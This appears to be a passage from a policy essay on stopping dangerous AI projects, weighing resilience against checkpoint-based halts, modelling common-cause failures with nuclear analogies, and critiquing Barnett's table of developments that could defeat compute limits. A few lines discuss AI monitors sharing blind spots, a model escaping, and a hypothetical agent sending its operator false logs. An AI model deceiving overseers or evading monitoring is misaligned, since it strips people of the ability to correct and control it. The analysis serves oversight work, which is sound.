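Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call reliance on a single chokepoint "brittle" because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. If society had neglected its other defenses, they write, the damage would be greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

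Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, freely available programs have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders adopted these programs and had an advantage over attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and learned to fix them faster. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

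For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. In the virus case, such measures might stop a customer who already had the design from making the virus. They would work whether the design came from a public model, a stolen one or a human expert, so they would still protect people if every checkpoint in the AI project failed.

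IFP has the best reply, though it also supports investing in resilience. In some fields, attackers may gain an advantage that defenders can't match in time. AI models can already help design working viral genomes, while medical countermeasures take time to develop and distribute. If automated research sped up AI progress, defenders would have even less time. Resilience could also limit the damage if developers lost control of an AI system, but it does little to prevent them from losing control.

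Building resilience would require action from many institutions, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record of organizing such action. Their proposal therefore depends on political competence, just as a halt does.

The two approaches can support each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave some defenders about nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview before releasing Fable 5. A large software company can fix a lot in that time, but the schools, hospitals and power grids that Kapoor and Narayanan consider poorly defended would probably need much longer.

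## How many of the checkpoints really count?

An AI project has at least seven checkpoints where someone could try to halt it, from the purchase of chips to customers' use of the finished model. Some of these checkpoints would fail if used, and a single problem could make several fail at once.

Chemical engineers face a similar question when they decide which of a plant's safeguards to rely on. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, a safeguard qualifies as an independent layer of protection only if it is effective, independent and auditable. Engineers often ignore auditability until someone has to do the audit.

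### Five tests

A working checkpoint in an AI project has to pass five tests:

1. Someone who could intervene can see what the project is doing there.
2. Someone has the authority to stop it.
3. They can notice the danger, decide and act within the time left.
4. The project can't go ahead without passing the checkpoint.
5. The stop lasts long enough to prevent the harm.

The next table applies these tests to an established American company in December 2026, from the US government's point of view. "Partly" means the answer depends on the kind of danger or on untested powers.

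| Checkpoint | Visible | Authority | In time | Unavoidable | Lasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supply | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Data center | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pre-training | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Post-training | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Internal use | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Release | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
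| Use after release | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

No checkpoint passes all five tests. The data center comes closest, but the government's legal power to close one quickly is doubtful, and the company could carry on elsewhere with its saved copies.

Different checkpoints would count for another project. A newcomer with no hardware has to buy or rent chips, so a government could use the chip supply to stop it in time. Primatech, a consultancy, makes the same point about industrial plants, where a safeguard may count as protection in one hazard scenario but not in another. Which checkpoints count also depends on who wants to stop the project. The company's managers have the authority to halt it at almost every stage.

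Congress could change most of the entries in the authority column to "Yes" by passing a law. It has much less control over the "Unavoidable" column. Whether a company needs a new pre-training run to build a dangerous model depends on how engineers make AI, and that keeps changing.

Even a checkpoint that passes every test works only if somebody uses it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button was marked, anyone was allowed to press it, and it would have worked at once. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

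Perez suggests asking what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts, as well as who has the authority to order one. The evidence is much clearer when someone is trapped in an escalator than it was in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic could cut off access at any time, but the company and the government disagreed about whether the evidence justified doing so.

### Why a count misleads

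Suppose a project has *n* checkpoints that fail with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on up to *q*ₙ. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, the chance that at least one checkpoint works is

1 − (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

If there are five checkpoints and each has a 40% chance of working, each fails 60% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, so five unreliable checkpoints seem to add up to good protection. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

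Now suppose that half the time, a single cause disables all five. For instance, the government may have decided that it can't afford to fall behind a rival country, so no official will use any of them. If *s* is the probability of the shared cause, the chance that at least one checkpoint works becomes

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

With *s* at 50%, the chance falls from 92% to about 46%. If the project has already passed two checkpoints when the first warning comes, three are left, and the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^3), or about 39%.

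Studying the checkpoints one at a time would miss part of the problem. Each works 20% of the time once the shared cause is included. An analyst who knew this but assumed the failures were independent would calculate the chance that at least one of the five works as 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, when the true figure is 46%.

The same formula shows which improvements would help most, starting from the five checkpoints and the 50% shared cause.

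| Change | Chance that at least one works |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46% |
| Add a sixth checkpoint of the same kind | 48% |
| Add five more of the same kind | Just under 50% |
| Add one that works only 20% of the time but that the shared cause can't disable | 57% |
| Halve the probability of the shared cause | 69% |

A government can never raise the chance of stopping a project in time above 50% by adding more checkpoints of the same kind. Adding one weak checkpoint that doesn't depend on the same conditions helps more than adding five stronger ones that do.

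*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about techniques for making AI systems safe. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable techniques that share the weaknesses of the rest.

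Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all require few extra resources, but the same five conditions might defeat all three. One of those conditions is a very large or sudden jump in AI ability. Such a jump would also leave governments less time to act at a checkpoint, so technical safeguards and checkpoints could fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on theoretical reasoning rather than measured failures.

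Setting up a checkpoint unrelated to the others may not require everyone's agreement. *Who Can Say No?* examines fifty older oversight mechanisms and finds that almost all began as a single rule at a single point, which one party adopted without waiting for anyone else.

### Barriers that fail together

Safety engineers call the use of several successive barriers "defense in depth". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) describes five levels:

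1. Prevent faults through cautious design and good construction.
2. Detect faults and bring the plant back under control.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Limit the damage from more severe accidents.
5. Protect people outside the plant after a release of radioactive material.

The levels should be as independent as is practical, so that the failure of one doesn't disable the next. A common-cause failure occurs when one event or defect disables several parts meant to back each other up.

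The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is an example. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut all six power lines into the plant. The operating reactors shut down automatically and cooling began, much as designed. Then a tsunami came over the protective walls and flooded the diesel generators and some of the batteries. It left only one of the site's emergency alternating-current supplies working and cut the plant off from the water it needed to carry heat away. With instruments also failing, operators couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactors, and the fuel in three of them melted.

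The plant had barriers at all five levels, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that the barriers at the first four were not independently effective. The earthquake and tsunami also damaged equipment and facilities needed for the fifth level, the emergency response outside the plant.

Another common cause was a mistaken belief. In *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, Gil quotes the agency's finding that people in Japan widely assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable". The plant operators accepted this, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. Several public bodies shared responsibility for safety, and it wasn't always clear which had authority. A mistaken belief can weaken barriers even when they belong to different institutions and share no equipment.

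Common-cause failures also happen without a natural disaster. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) counted 131 such events among emergency diesel generators at American plants from 1980 to 1995, along with 1,346 independent failures. Some of the 131 events only partly impaired the generators. In one kind of human error, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency generators at the same time to test the fuel.

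Even a small share of common-cause failures can make a plant's backups much less reliable. Suppose each of two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 1,000.

Nuclear operators can reduce this risk by learning from a single fault. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that staff most often discovered a common cause when they tested one part, found a defect, and then inspected its backup and found the same defect. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure similarly led Anthropic to search its own test records. The nuclear industry also has a long record of failures from which to estimate probabilities, whereas AI companies and governments have only a few halts to study.

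### What could disable several AI checkpoints at once?

Several checkpoints could fail together if a government lost track of the chips. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI and found that all of them need substantial control over computing power. A government that didn't know where the chips were would struggle to inspect data centers, enforce a limit on training or prevent people from running a forbidden model, because all three checkpoints rely on the same list of chips.

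Automated research is another shared cause, because it leaves less time at every stage after the first warning. Political pressure can be one too, because officials who believe that a rival country will win unless American companies hurry are less willing to restrict training, block a release or withdraw a model.

Using AI systems to check other AI systems could introduce a more technical common cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI models write, defend and test. If the models resemble one another, the one writing the software may introduce a flaw that the one defending it misses and the one testing it never looks for. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. A company that used versions of one model to do research,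 monitor the researchers and summarize the test results might therefore have one checkpoint where it seemed to have three.

A capable system could also cause several failures deliberately, like the hypothetical agent that sent its operator false logs.

Checkpoints that might fail together for lack of political will could also be strengthened together. An alarming accident, for example, might persuade officials to inspect data centers, suspend training and delay releases all at once. Relying on this would still be risky, because the accident might itself be the kind of harm the checkpoints were needed to prevent.

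### Fifteen ways to lose the option of stopping

Barnett thinks 15 developments could leave governments unable to enforce a limit on training compute. These developments also affect one another. For each development, the next table shows which others it could directly cause, which it would make worse, and Barnett's rating of how easily governments could reverse it. A "dangerous model" is one that Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous.

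| Development | Reversing it | Could directly cause | Would worsen the effects of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing track of existing chips | Difficult | A dangerous model | Training across small sites, better methods, failed research limits, refused inspections, weak enforcement |
| Losing track of new chips | Difficult | A dangerous model | The same five |
| Cheating on chip monitoring | Possible | A dangerous model, refused inspections | Training across small sites |
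| Training across small sites | Difficult | A dangerous model | Better methods, release of a dangerous model, refused inspections |
| Better methods | Almost impossible | A dangerous model | Training across small sites |
| New kinds of AI, or longer inference | Almost impossible | A dangerous model | Refused inspections |
| Failed research limits | Difficult | Training across small sites, better methods, new kinds of AI | None |
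| A dangerous model | Almost impossible | Its release, release of an autonomous model | Failed research limits |
| Release of a dangerous model | Almost impossible | None | Failed research limits |
| Release of an autonomous model | Almost impossible | None | None |
| Society's dependence on AI | Difficult | None | A dangerous model, its release, AI companies' influence |
| AI companies' influence | Possible | None | Society's dependence on AI, refused inspections |
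| States refusing inspections | Possible | Failed research limits, a dangerous model | Losing track of existing and new chips, cheating on chip monitoring |
| Weak enforcement | Possible | Failed research limits | Refused inspections |
| Geopolitical change | Difficult | A dangerous model | Losing track of existing and new chips, refused inspections, weak enforcement |

Eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to a dangerous model, and eight could make states refuse inspections or make a refusal more damaging. One failure can lead to several others. If states refuse inspections, limits on research may fail. Researchers may then find better methods, someone may use these to train a dangerous model below the compute limit, and the model may get out.

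These links also make the "possible" ratings less reassuring. Cheating on chip monitoring or refusing inspections could lead directly to a dangerous model, and weak enforcement could lead to one indirectly by causing research limits to fail. A state that refused inspectors for a year might later let them in, but that would be too late if it had already trained such a model. So governments can recover from a delay in responding to these developments only if they act before the delay causes something worse.

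The table contains no probabilities. Barnett marks where one development *may* cause another, so likely and remote links look the same, and nobody can use the table to calculate the chance of losing the option to stop.

### How well does Barnett support his ratings?

His fullest argument is that nobody could undo the creation of a dangerous model, because its owner couldn't prove to rival states that every copy was gone. But a careful developer might delete every copy even if it couldn't prove it, so "almost impossible" is a judgment about trust between states as much as about what engineers can do.

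Barnett also gives some reason to think states could change their minds about inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He supports the "difficult" rating for geopolitical change mainly with the example of a hypothetical war between the United States and China, after which the two governments would have to rebuild diplomatic contacts before they could negotiate.

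Other ratings have less support. Barnett calls better methods almost impossible to reverse, presumably because people can't unlearn them. But he calls training across small sites only difficult to reverse, though it also depends on methods that anyone can copy once researchers publish them. Governments could respond to such training by monitoring smaller clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which may explain the milder rating. However, they could also respond to better methods by lowering the compute limit, and Barnett doesn't explain why the two cases differ.

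His table gives lost chips a single rating of "difficult", but the text describes two situations. He writes that the wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible, while chips in hidden facilities would be easier to recover if there were enough political support.

He rates AI companies' influence as reversible but doesn't say how governments would reverse it. His discussion suggests the opposite, since he expects the companies to grow richer and more powerful, and perhaps to use their own systems to sway public opinion.

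Barnett's most important assumption is in his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model. The definition includes models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and any model that someone could modify to do either. Barnett says that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, but he doesn't test them against this definition. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, which makes his claim harder to take for granted.

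If some existing models already qualify, then one of the developments he considers almost impossible to reverse has already happened, and by his own reasoning governments should be monitoring inference now. If only models that can directly cause a catastrophe count, governments may have more time, but they would be ignoring the models most likely to help build such a model.
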